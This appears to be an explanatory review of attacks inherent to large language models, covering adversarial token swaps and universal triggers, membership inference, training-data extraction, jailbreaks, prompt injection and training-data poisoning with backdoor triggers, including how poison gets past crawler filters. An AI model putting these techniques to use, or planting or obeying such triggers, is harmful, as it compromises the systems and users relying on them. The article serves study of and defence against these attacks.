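# AI-inherent vulnerabilities of large language models: adversarial, inference, extraction and instruction-tuning attacks

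## The four attack classes and the parts of a language model they exploit

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a given text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do many search engines, coding tools and customer-service systems. These products can have ordinary software security holes, such as a badly configured server. They also have weaknesses that come from how the model works and how its developers train it, which remain even when the surrounding software has no faults. An attacker can plant text in the training data, extract private text that the model stored during training, or word a request so that the model breaks the rules its developers taught it.

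In *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2023) call these weaknesses AI-inherent vulnerabilities. They collected 281 papers on language models and security, 144 of them about vulnerabilities. Four of their attack classes are adversarial, inference, extraction and instruction-tuning attacks. Roughly, adversarial attacks corrupt what a model learns, inference and extraction attacks get information out of it, and instruction-tuning attacks exploit its training to follow instructions.

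### How a model turns text into probabilities

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the tokens so far (the context) to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

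Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". The network gives "all" a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system picks one token, adds it to the context and repeats the whole computation for each new token in the answer.

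Always taking the top token produces dull, repetitive text, so most systems draw a token at random according to the probabilities. They often first divide the logits by a setting called the temperature. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, while a high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a compliant answer on the next, so an attacker has a reason to ask again.

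Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs. At each position in the training text, the right answer is the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the loss of a whole text is the average over its tokens. The training program then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it.

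Take a text of three tokens, to which a model gives the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. With natural logarithms:

loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) ÷ 3 = 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and is easier to picture. A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity can also be calculated from the probability of the whole text. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the text has a probability of 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4.

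Suppose the model gives those three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, as it might if the text had appeared many times in its training data. The loss falls to 0.056 and the perplexity to 1.06. Several attacks on the privacy of training data start from a gap like this one. The signal is ambiguous, though, because a cliché or a standard legal notice also has a low perplexity, whether or not that particular copy was in the training data. Comparing the perplexities of two models does not always help. Jurafsky and Martin warn that such comparisons are hard when the models split text into tokens differently.

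### From pretraining to deployment

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train the network to predict the next token of an enormous text collection, most of it scraped from the web. C4, a public collection of English web text, has 156 billion tokens, and the later Dolma has three trillion. That is too much for people to read, so developers use automatic filters to remove junk, duplicates and personal details. Jurafsky and Martin note that this filtering is not sufficient to keep private information out. Anyone who publishes on the web may therefore contribute training data, and a model can store a phone number that was accidentally posted online in its weights and reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

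A freshly pretrained model continues text, even when the text is a question. In instruction tuning, developers train it further, with the same loss, on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, which follows, people mark one of two responses to the same prompt as accepted and the other as rejected, and developers train the model towards the accepted one. Much of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, happens at this stage. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for help with embezzlement, where the accepted response refuses and the rejected one starts to explain how.

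Safety training therefore comes after a model has learned a good deal of harmful knowledge from the web. Attackers can target this training to restore the unwanted capabilities, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as report AI 100-2 E2025.

A company deploys a model either by hosting it and selling access or by releasing the weights for anyone to download. An operator who builds a product on the model usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's text. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long. Web pages, documents and search results may be added to the same context, and the network processes all of it as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of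 the security problems of language-model applications to this design. Instructions and data share one channel, so text supplied as data can work as an instruction. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes a command typed into a form field.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker's options depend on which of these stages they can reach. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four attacker capabilities for generative models. An attacker with training data control can insert or change some of the texts from which a model learns. They might tamper with pretraining data, or be one of the many people from whom developers collect instructions and ratings. An attacker with model control can change the weights. Anyone can do this to a model with published weights, and customers can do it to a limited extent where a company sells fine-tuning, which is further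 training on the customer's own examples. Every user has query access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs. An attacker with resource control can edit a web page or document that the model will read while it works for someone else, and may never send the model a prompt.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box access includes the weights and gradients, while black-box access includes only outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two, as when an attacker knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Some black-box interfaces return token probabilities along with the text, and others return only the text. If an interface gives the probability of each token in a text the attacker chooses, the attacker can compute the loss of that text as in the three-token example.

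Keeping a model's weights secret gives a company limited protection, because an attacker can develop a hostile input on an open model, with full white-box access, and then try it on a closed one. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the input may work there too. Attackers can also gain capabilities in stages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker who starts as an ordinary user with query access, gains resource control by planting text on a public web page, and waits for an application to retrieve the page. The attacker then uses the resulting behaviour to gain more access, and may end up with the application's permissions.

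### The survey's classes and their members

Yao and colleagues define AI-inherent vulnerabilities as those that "stem from the very nature and architecture of LLMs". Their contrast class, non-AI-inherent vulnerabilities, has three members:

- Remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the server that hosts an application. Yao and colleagues cite a study that found vulnerabilities in 17 of 51 tested apps, 16 of them of this type.
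- Side channels, which leak information through the system around the model, such as its data filters or output monitors.
- Supply-chain vulnerabilities, which enter with third-party datasets, pretrained models and plugins.

A rough test of whether a vulnerability is inherent to the model is to imagine the same weights running behind flawless software. The server would no longer execute stray commands, but a model that had memorised someone's address would still have memorised it. The test does not settle every case. In the study of 51 apps, attackers reached the server through prompts, so a weakness in the model gave them access to a weakness in the software. A poisoned dataset from a third party is both a supply-chain problem and a data-poisoning problem. Yao and colleagues list prompt injection as non-inherent in their introduction but as inherent in their detailed classification. The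 detailed classification is the better guide, because prompt injection exploits the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in the model's own input.

**Adversarial attacks**, as the survey uses the term, are attacks on training. In data poisoning, the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data to degrade or bias the model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker makes a particular behaviour appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so the model seems normal to anyone who does not know the trigger.

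**Inference attacks** use a model's responses or other behaviour to deduce something its operator did not mean to disclose. Membership inference tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If developers trained a model on the records of one clinic's patients, for example, it reveals that a person was a patient there. Attribute inference deduces personal characteristics such as location, income or sex. The survey's main example is a study in which models inferred these from people's Reddit profiles. It fits the general definition poorly, because the private information is about the author of a text that someone shows to the model and need not be in the training data.

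**Extraction attacks** recover training data or the model itself. Training-data extraction gets the model to print a letter it was trained on, whereas membership inference might establish only that the letter was in the training data. Model theft uses the model's outputs to copy its abilities or recover some of its weights. In gradient leakage, several parties train a model together and exchange gradients, and an eavesdropper may reconstruct the training text from them. In practice inference and extraction overlap, since an attacker who makes a model produce thousands of passages can use membership inference to pick out the memorised ones. Yao and colleagues judged research on model theft to be limited and mostly theoretical, and thought that the size and secrecy of the leading models protected them. That judgement is now dated, since Vassilev and colleagues report an attack that recovered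 one layer of the weights of commercial models, up to symmetries, through queries alone.

**Instruction-tuning attacks** target models that have learned to follow instructions. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker's text replaces the instructions the model should follow. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two by the failure involved: a jailbreak violates a safety policy, while an injection makes the system treat the attacker's content as a command. The system may then leak data or misuse a tool without any forbidden text appearing. Denial of service, also in this class, uses inputs that require so much computation that the service slows down or stops.

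The survey has a fifth inherent class, the exploitation of bias and unfairness. It covers prejudiced outputs, which arise with or without an attacker, and is not treated here. *Large language models in 6G security* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) restates all five classes and adds a sixth for "zero-day attacks", meaning hidden behaviour that survives later safety training. Under the survey's definitions, that would be a backdoor.

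### Two misleading names

In most of the literature, "adversarial attack" usually means altering an input, such as a few pixels of a picture or a few words of a text, so that a trained model gets the answer wrong. Vassilev and colleagues call the altered input an adversarial example and the attack evasion, and they use "adversarial machine learning" for the whole field, including privacy attacks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the broad sense of "adversarial attack" but cover only poisoning and backdoors under that term, which they say are the most discussed. Their survey therefore has no proper category for altered inputs, though some appear under jailbreaks, where an attacker runs an automated search for a string that defeats a refusal.

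An instruction-tuning attack targets a model that has already been instruction-tuned, not the tuning stage itself as the name suggests, and the attacker typically needs only a prompt. Corrupting the tuning examples is data poisoning, which belongs with the adversarial attacks. The name suits jailbreaks and prompt injection fairly well, since both depend on a model that does what text tells it to do. It suits denial of service badly, because inputs that waste energy and time also work against image-recognition networks, which follow no instructions.

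The names of individual attacks are even less consistent. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, gathered 932 security papers and used a language model to extract the attacks on deployed models that the papers mention. Merging duplicates reduced the 6,366 mentions to 2,521 distinct attacks. One well-known method for computing hostile inputs appeared under 29 names. The counts are approximate, because the extraction step caught 76 of 85 attacks in a spot check, but an unfamiliar attack name may well refer to an old attack. In the same collection, 712 papers mention jailbreaking and only 55 mention the disclosure of non-public information. Part of that imbalance probably comes from the source, a database built around attacks on deployed models. Even so, a short list of published attacks in a class does not show that models are safe from that class.

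### Sorting by what the attacker wants

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues avoids some of these problems by sorting attacks by the attacker's objective, capability and knowledge, and by the stage of learning, rather than by attack name. It recognises four objectives for attacks on generative models: disrupting the service for others (availability), making the system produce wrong or hostile results (integrity), obtaining restricted information (privacy), and getting around the owner's limits on use (misuse). Misuse was added for generative models, where a jailbreak gives the user the output they asked for and the owner is the one who objects.

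The table places the survey's attacks in both schemes.

| Attack | Class in Yao and colleagues | What the attacker needs | Objective in the terms of Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adversarial | Control of some training data | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Adversarial | Control of training data or of the weights, then the trigger in an input | Integrity, privacy or misuse |
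| Membership inference | Inference | Queries, preferably with token probabilities | Privacy |
| Attribute inference | Inference | Queries and some text or data about a person | Privacy |
| Training-data extraction | Extraction | Queries | Privacy |
| Model theft | Extraction | Queries | Privacy |
| Gradient leakage | Extraction | Sight of gradients during shared training | Privacy |
| Jailbreak | Instruction-tuning | Queries | Misuse |
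| Prompt injection | Instruction-tuning | Queries, or control of a document the model reads | Any of the four |
| Denial of service | Instruction-tuning | Queries | Availability |

NIST's scheme places inference and extraction under a single objective and splits up the instruction-tuning class. Prompt injection appears under every objective, which makes sense because it is a way to gain access, and the result depends on what the attacker does next. NIST's scheme is probably more useful than the survey's for someone defending a particular product, because it leads directly to the question of who has access to which input. The survey's classes group attacks that work by a similar mechanism, which makes them easier to explain.

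Neither scheme guarantees that a defence will hold. Modern cryptography often rests on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues observe that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work in tests. The main exception is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the trained model. By definition, it caps the success of membership inference, but it does not stop someone from copying the model.

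### Repeated attempts

Most evidence about attacks and defences takes the form of an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test prompts on which an attack achieves its aim. A low rate can mislead when an attacker can try again at little cost. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

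1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. After 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. If a defence cuts p to 0.1%, the chance still reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is roughly true when an attacker resends one prompt and the system samples a new answer each time. The formula can be badly wrong when applied to a success rate averaged over many prompts. Suppose 1 prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who repeats one randomly chosen prompt 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who tries each of the 100 prompts once is certain to succeed. Attackers who learn from each failure can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. For similar reasons, Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations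 may understate what people with more time, money or luck than the testers could achieve.

How large n can get depends on the attack. An attacker who poisons training data usually has to wait for the next training run to try again, whereas one with query access can send thousands of prompts in a day. Operators can limit queries per account, but an attacker with many accounts can get around that limit, and it does not apply to a downloaded copy of the model.

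## Altered inputs that cause wrong outputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a trained model answer incorrectly, although a person would still answer correctly. The attacker does not change the model's weights. Adversarial examples affect ordinary tasks, such as sorting news stories, answering questions and doing arithmetic, as well as the refusals that jailbreaks target.

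### From pixels to tokens

The basic method comes from work on images. An image classifier has the same kind of loss as a language model, based on the probability it gives to the right label. An attacker with white-box access keeps the weights fixed, uses the gradient to find how each pixel value affects the loss, and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

These small steps add up because a picture has so many pixels. If a picture has 150,000 values between 0 and 1, and the gradient averages 0.001 in size, moving every value by 0.01 in the harmful direction raises the loss by about 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 1.5. A person probably wouldn't see the change, but it divides the probability of the right label by e^1.5, or about 4.5, so a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.2.

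Text is harder to attack in this way. A language model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each token, and the attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers too. But users submit tokens, not embeddings, and slightly changing one token's embedding usually gives numbers that match no token. The attacker therefore has to replace whole tokens, which a reader can see. A replacement can also change the correct answer. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of changing "good" to "bad" in a film review, where a classifier would be right to change its output.

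### Scoring a token swap

HotFlip finds harmful swaps without trying them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace one token in a 20-token text, and running the model on each would be slow. The attacker instead runs the model forwards once to get the loss and backwards once to get the gradient at each token's embedding. In the embedding form of the method, this formula then estimates the effect of any swap:

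estimated rise in loss = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means that the attacker multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the old embedding be (1, 0) and the gradient (0.5, −2), with two candidate replacements:

- For (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), and the score is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −2) = −2.5.
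- For (1, −1), the difference is (0, −1), and the score is (0 × 0.5) + (−1 × −2) = +2.

The attacker chooses (1, −1). The other swap would probably make the model more confident in the right answer. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer instead and picks the swap with the lowest score.

The scores are only estimates, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the old embedding, and the slope may change between there and the new one. An attacker can therefore use the scores to shortlist a few candidates, then run the model on each. To change several tokens, the attacker can use a beam search, which keeps the few most promising altered texts at each step and tries further changes to each.

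Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Changing one letter of the word "mood" switched a story's label from world news (57% confidence) to science and technology (95% confidence). When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, the classifier mislabeled more than 90% of the stories with at least 90% confidence. The changes lowered people's median accuracy only slightly, from 87.49% to 85.71%.

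### Synonyms and universal triggers

Swapping whole words while keeping the meaning proved much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, replacing a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps per review, they fooled the classifier on 41 reviews, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Looser rules would allow more swaps, but more of those swaps would change the review's meaning.

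Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string that would cause a chosen error when added to any otherwise unchanged input. The search starts with a repeated filler word attached to a batch of texts. It averages the gradient over the batch, swaps the string's tokens to lower the loss for the wrong answer, and repeats. Anyone can use the resulting string without access to the model's internals. The string exploits what the model learned from ordinary training data, whereas a backdoor trigger works because an attacker planted it.

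Adding three words to positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another task, models predicted whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. Adding one word reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. Several of the most effective words were negations. Wallace and colleagues link this to biases in the training data, which apparently led the models to predict a contradiction when certain words appeared, without really comparing the sentences.

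### Irrelevant and reworded text in recent models

Those classifiers were small and did one job each. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, tested whether irrelevant sentences could also mislead reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They had an attacking model add text before or after each of 1,618 maths problems and revise it up to 20 times, stopping once DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong. They then checked which changes also worked on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and picked three sentences that could go with any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about cats, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

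On a sample of 225 problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% when an error with any of the three sentences counted. This tripling is weaker evidence than it looks, because 1.5% is only about three problems and three tries give a model more chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single try, three independent tries would raise it to 4.4% even if the sentences had no effect. The results for single sentences are more informative. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the cat fact apparently made no difference, although according to the paper's abstract it more than doubles the chance of an error.

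Rewording has a larger effect, but much of it is lost when results are averaged. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrased questions on facts and mathematics. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not explain a changed answer. People who checked about 1,250 paraphrase pairs agreed in 92–98% of cases that the meaning was the same. On some tests, up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, but average accuracy mostly moved by 0 to 5 points because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

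*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) measured worst-case accuracy, which counts a problem as correct only if the model answers the original and every reworded version correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 94.8% on the original wording but only 38.0% on this measure. Such a drop is possible even if a typical rewording breaks few answers. The study used about 20 rewordings per problem across its benchmarks, and a model with an independent 5% chance of failing each one would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The worst case matters when an attacker can choose the wording, while the average is a better guide for ordinary users. The study also relied on another model to confirm that each rewording kept the same answer, and did not measure how well that model's judgements agreed with people's.

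Typing errors are a cruder change that also affects newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in 10% of words. GPT-5.4's average accuracy over four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. With its reasoning mode on, it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%, though the samples were small. Adding filler such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models in the study, probably because filler leaves the other tokens intact, while a misspelt word breaks into unusual tokens. Many of the failures on GSM8K involved typos in numbers, which may change the problem itself, so some of the lost accuracy may not reflect mistakes by the model.

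Irrelevant text harms a model's answers more when it resembles the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of distracting text to 11 tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use. A model wrote the misleading text in the last column of the table to look relevant without helping. The scores are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results.

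| Model | No added text | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

The drop in scores varied greatly by task. Misleading text lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 87.3 to 37.4 on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics.

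Some newer models handle simpler distractions well. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles, adding 20 irrelevant rules lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy only from 99.65% to 98.78%. The same rules lowered the accuracy of a model listed as "Claude-S-4-6" from 85.94% to 76.56%. Reasoning does not reliably protect a model from distraction. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), one reasoning model stayed at 100% accuracy with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules. Resistance to distraction therefore seems to depend on the particular model and task, and a high score on clean questions does not reliably predict it.

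### Transfer between models

An attacker without the target's weights can still use the gradient methods to develop an attack on another model. An attack that also works on the target is said to transfer. Models trained on similar text can learn the same shortcuts, so a word that misleads one may mislead others.

Wallace and colleagues found words that caused errors in two sentence-comparison models, then tested them on a third. The words cut the third model's accuracy from 90.88% to about 1% or less on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. Their results on reading comprehension were less predictable. One string made the original model give the attacker's chosen answer to 31.6% of "why" questions. The same string worked on 49.7% with a model that used different embeddings. A string for "who" questions worked on 48.3% with the original model but only 4.2% with the other.

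Transfer rates can also include attacks that changed the meaning of the question. Of the 574 altered maths problems that fooled DeepSeek V3, R1's answers to 114 were also marked wrong, a transfer rate of 20%. Rajeev and colleagues checked these 114 by hand and found that only 60% had kept their original meaning. R1 was actually wrong on about 80% of those, so the true transfer rate was closer to 10%.

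Transfer across model families can be much weaker. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), strings optimised on a small Qwen model succeeded roughly 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, but under 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Low transfer gives some protection against an attacker who can make only one attempt, but less against one who can produce many candidates and test them on the target.

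### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most direct defence. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model and adds the altered inputs, with their correct answers, to the training examples. The aim is to choose weights that minimise

average over training texts of (the highest loss that any allowed change can cause)

In practice, developers can't check every allowed change, so they use an attack that quickly finds a change that causes a wrong output. The defence depends on both which changes are allowed and how strong the attack is.

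Ebrahimi and colleagues compared several versions of their news classifier. The table gives each version's error rate on unaltered stories and the success rate of the same strong attack against it.

| Training | Error on unaltered stories | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise added to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
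| With gradient-chosen character changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random changes barely helped, because an attacker who uses the gradient finds changes that random sampling rarely produces. Even the best version failed more than two-thirds of the time. To save computation, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose all the changes to each training text at once from a single gradient. The final test used a beam search attack, which recalculated the gradient as the text changed and found more damaging combinations. The researchers also trained and tested only on character replacements, so the results don't show whether the model would resist inserted or deleted characters.

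Adversarial training lowers the loss on the changes a model sees in training, but it does not ensure that the model behaves well on other changes. A classifier that has learned to ignore misspellings may still be misled by a negation or an irrelevant sentence. Training on more kinds of attack covers more cases, but it takes more computation and still leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of.

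Training on altered inputs can make a model worse. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on examples with distracting text, its score with random documents fell from 35.7 to 21.2, which they attribute to the model losing abilities it already had. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its output, worked better. Rewarding the model for giving the right answer and for picking out the useful information in its reasoning raised the score to 55.5. With misleading text, the same method raised the score only from 24.6 to 33.4.

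### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Testing a model only against a fixed set of known attacks can make it look much safer than it is. In adaptive evaluation, the testers know how the defence works, design their attack around it, and change the attack as they see the results. If a spelling checker cleans the input, for example, they look for correctly spelt words that cause an error. If the defence makes the gradient useless, they search for inputs that cause errors by sending queries to the model instead.

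In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) show that a model can resist common attack phrases and still be vulnerable to text found by automated search. They tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among answers set by a developer and returns a probability for each. Common attack phrases changed no correct answers in 10,240 tests. They then searched for short endings to add to a document, using Jev's probabilities to see which edits brought it closer to the wrong answer. The endings could not name the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same. With a separate search for each document, the attack succeeded on 58 of 180 documents. A search of 2,000 queries took about two minutes.

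They also searched for one ending per dataset that would work on many documents, using ten documents for each search. These endings changed the answers for 43% of documents not used in the search, while a neutral note changed none. The rate ranged from 10% on news topics to 67% on patents. One ending, found on computer science papers, changed 90–100% of answers in five other datasets with different questions. Hiding the probabilities would make this search harder but would not stop someone who already had a working ending.

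A successful attack in an adaptive test shows that the defence has a real weakness, but a failed attack does not prove that the defence is sound. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what access the testers had, which changes they allowed and how many queries they made.

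## Poisoned training data

Unlike an adversarial example, data poisoning changes the model's weights. The attacker needs no access to the developer's computers, because the developer collects the harmful text and trains on it as usual.

### How poison gets into the data

An attacker can start by publishing text on the web. Crawlers, the programs that collect pages, may never visit a new website, but an attacker can also use sites that developers already collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would poison about 0.27% of the Dolma training set.

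Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content separately. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and put new content at the old addresses. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M this way for about $60. LAION-400M is a list of some 400 million captioned images.

Poisoned text also has to get past the developer's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a training set. They simulated the posts by replacing the real comments on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with short questions and answers. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, a recent open training set. Each percentage in the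 table is a share of the pages that passed the previous stage.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying the five rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the final set would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments, so an attacker who targets only pages with comments would need about 6,300. The real numbers may be higher, since some sites block automated posts, and other developers use different filters. Graf and colleagues also tested online advertisements and found that they don't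 work, because Common Crawl saves a page before its advertisements load.

Instruction-tuning sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, and developers often keep them private, but outsiders write many of the examples. Organisations often crowdsource them (*Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2024), and some sets include examples submitted by users (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, 2023). An attacker might also get a job with a contractor that supplies the data, though Souly and colleagues say researchers know less about how practical this would be.

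### General damage and targeted changes

The training program treats a poisoned document like any other and adjusts the weights to make its text more likely. Suppose a document has some ordinary prose, then a rare phrase, then nonsense. The model gives nonsense a low probability after the phrase, so the loss is high, and the update makes nonsense slightly more likely in that context. One update does very little, but later poisoned documents push the weights in a similar direction. Clean documents almost never contain the phrase, so training on them does little to reverse the effect, although long training on clean text can gradually weaken it.

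This is a targeted change, because the model still writes normally when the phrase is absent. An attacker may instead want to make the model worse at everything. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of label flipping, in which an attacker swaps the correct labels in a classifier's training data for wrong ones.

For general damage, the share of poisoned data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matching models on clean and partly corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. If perplexity rises from 10 to 11, the relative increase is 0.1. They found that

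relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a developer doubles the size of the dataset without adding poison, the poisoned share halves and the damage falls by a factor of 2^a.

By a simple argument, the exponent a should be 2. A small share of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to that share. If the clean model was at the minimum of its loss curve, where the curve is almost flat, the loss rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so the real process must be less smooth. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is a combination of extreme values and training that stops early, but for language models they offer this only as a hypothesis.

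Targeted poison can also work without a special phrase. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. With 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) preferred the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data reduced the difference to 2.3 percentage points.

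### The older assumption of a fixed percentage

Research on pretraining used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the whole dataset. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025, first posted in 2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues found that poisoning 0.1% of the data was enough for three of four attacks to have a measurable effect after later training. An attack that made the model produce gibberish needed only 0.001%.

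For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% of the training data is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more data. The experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* could not test whether attackers need a fixed percentage or a fixed number of documents. Models of every size trained on the same number of tokens, so a given percentage was always the same number of documents. The models also completed only 5% of a full training run.

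Souly and colleagues report that, in earlier work on instruction tuning, Wan and colleagues needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a model treat a chosen phrase as negative. If the phrase were a politician's name, for example, the model would have trouble classifying or summarising texts about that politician. Wan and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so they did not establish whether 100 examples would be enough in a much larger dataset.

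### The 250-document result

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published a direct test of whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, which brought the total to 24 combinations. They ran each combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

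Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400–900 random tokens. The average length was 1,680 tokens, probably because the models' own tokenizer split the gibberish into smaller pieces. For the largest model, the smallest successful dose was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% of the training data

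The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, a share more than 20 times as large.

To test the attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which indicated noticeably degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

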